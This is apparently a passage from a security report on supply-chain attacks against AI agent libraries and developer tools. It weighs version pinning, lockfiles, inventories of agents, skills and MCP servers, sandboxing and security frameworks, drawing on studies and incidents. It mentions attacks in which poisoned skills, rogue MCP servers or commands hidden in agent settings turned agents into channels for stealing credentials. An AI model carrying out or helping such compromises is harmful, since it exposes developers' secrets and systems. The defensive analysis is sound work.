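Two of the three attacks on agent libraries since July 2026, those on MemOS and Agent Framework, didn't need an install script. But Tensorlake's attackers still used one in October, and Agent Framework is a Python package, which npm's rules never covered, so these cases don't show that attackers have abandoned install scripts. Blocking scripts helps most on machines that install a package without running it, but developers usually run an agent library soon after installing it.

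### Pinning versions

Security guides often advise developers to pin dependencies to exact versions. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested this advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm.

For each project, the study worked out which packages npm would have installed at five dates over a year, both with the project's real settings and with every direct dependency pinned. It then counted the links through which a malicious update could have arrived automatically.

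| Average per project | As published | Direct dependencies pinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links open to automatic updates | 432 | 428 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning barely reduced the exposure because a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning increased the exposure because of how npm resolves conflicting versions. About a quarter of the GitHub projects were that large.

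The study assumes that developers never update a pinned package by hand, so the last two rows look worse than they would for a careful team. It also counts opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

A lockfile gives more protection because it records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. A team that installed strictly from a lockfile written before 11 May would not have received the malicious TanStack versions. But the protection lasts only until somebody regenerates the file, and a library's lockfile doesn't apply to the projects that use it. Some tools also bypass the lockfile, as Nx Console did.

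Coordinated pinning would work better, according to He and colleagues. If 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on average. npm doesn't let packages pass their full list of pinned versions to the projects that use them, but if it did, the reduction could reach 75%.

Pinning also conflicts with quick patching. Vishal Agarwal of Averlo told ReversingLabs that the right choice depends on what each dependency can reach and how much damage a compromise would do. A lockfile with a short wait before each update seems a reasonable balance for most teams, as long as urgent security fixes can skip the wait.

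### Keeping an inventory

A software inventory shortens the time an organisation spends working out whether an attack affected it, though it doesn't prevent attacks by itself. Cisco Talos' *protecting supply chain 2026* advises organisations to list, as well as they can, the software libraries and frameworks they use. Recording version numbers also helps, because only some versions of the MemOS plugin were malicious.

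An ordinary list of dependencies can miss OpenClaw on a Cline user's machine, SANDWORM_MODE's MCP server and the commands that Mini Shai-Hulud added to settings files. An inventory therefore needs to cover the agents on each machine, their skills and MCP servers, and any commands the agents run automatically. Comparing today's inventory with last week's could reveal such additions even when no scanner recognises them.

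Few tools produce such a list. Bhardwaj compared seven tools and proposals for agent security. Only his own, SkillFortify, generated a full bill of materials for skills, and one other generated a partial one. His comparison predates much of 2026, so more tools may do it now.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox could have limited the damage in most of these cases, provided it surrounded the right program.

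In the Nx attack, restricting only the agent would have done little, because the malware ran outside it and stole most of the secrets itself. A container around the whole development environment, without the developer's personal tokens inside, would have confined both the malware and the agent. In the Cline attack, the same kind of container would have confined OpenClaw, and deleting the container would have removed OpenClaw too.

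Agent libraries such as MemOS and Agent Framework are harder to isolate, because they run inside an agent that needs its keys to work. Giving each agent only the keys it needs, with narrow permissions, would have reduced the loss. Allowing connections only to known addresses would also have reduced it, because both pieces of malware had to send out the data they collected.

Build pipelines need the same restriction. GitHub is testing a network firewall for GitHub Actions, but the test version only records outgoing traffic, which could help investigators after an attack. GitHub plans to add blocking later.

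Bhardwaj proves that a skill cannot gain more access than its declared permissions and those it legitimately receives from others. The proof assumes a perfect sandbox, but real sandboxes have flaws, such as the one Anthropic fixed in Claude Code in February 2026.

Agents also need wide access to be useful, so sandboxing works best at blocking access that the task doesn't require. In these cases, that included access to browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and credentials for unrelated cloud accounts.

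### Security frameworks tested against real attacks

Many organisations choose their controls from a published framework. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such frameworks against SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j. In the Log4j case, attackers exploited an accidental flaw in a widely used logging library from late 2021.

The researchers read 106 reports on the three incidents and used a standard catalogue to sort the attackers' actions into 114 techniques. The ten frameworks together recommend 73 distinct tasks. The researchers matched these tasks to the techniques they counter using four methods, one of which relied on a language model, and kept the matches that at least three of the methods produced.

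They then calculated how complete each framework was, meaning the share of the useful tasks that it included.

| Framework | SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST 800-161, US government guidance | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| SSDF, a US government framework for secure development | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| SLSA | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| All ten combined | 92% | 91% | 90% |

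SLSA's score is low mostly because it covers only builds, not the rest of an organisation's security. The score also counts every task equally. An attack usually needs several steps to succeed, so one control that blocks an essential step can matter more than ten that address minor steps.

All ten frameworks lacked three useful tasks: supporting open-source projects (with money, for example), scanning each environment for abnormal behaviour, and arranging incident-response partnerships. The first is especially relevant to XZ, whose only maintainer was an exhausted volunteer.

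Hamer and colleagues also found that the frameworks' advice on updating dependencies left out staged adoption, where an organisation tries a new version on a few systems before using it everywhere. Distributions such as Debian did this with XZ, which kept the backdoor off most systems. Staging and waiting both delay wide use, but staging also gives somebody like Freund a chance to notice a problem, which partly answers the objection that somebody must install first.

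The researchers ranked the tasks by multiplying the number of incidents each applied to by the number of techniques it countered. Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job requires, scored highest, at 90, followed by system monitoring and restrictions on network traffic. Multi-factor authentication scored only four, but human approval with a second factor would have been far more useful than that in the agent cases, where attackers repeatedly published with stolen tokens. Any such ranking depends heavily on which attacks the researchers choose.

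The study also measures whether a framework mentions a suitable task, not how well the task works. None of its three incidents involved an AI agent, so it cannot show whether the frameworks would protect an organisation against a poisoned skill, a rogue MCP server or a command hidden in an agent's settings. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the attacks of 2025 and 2026.
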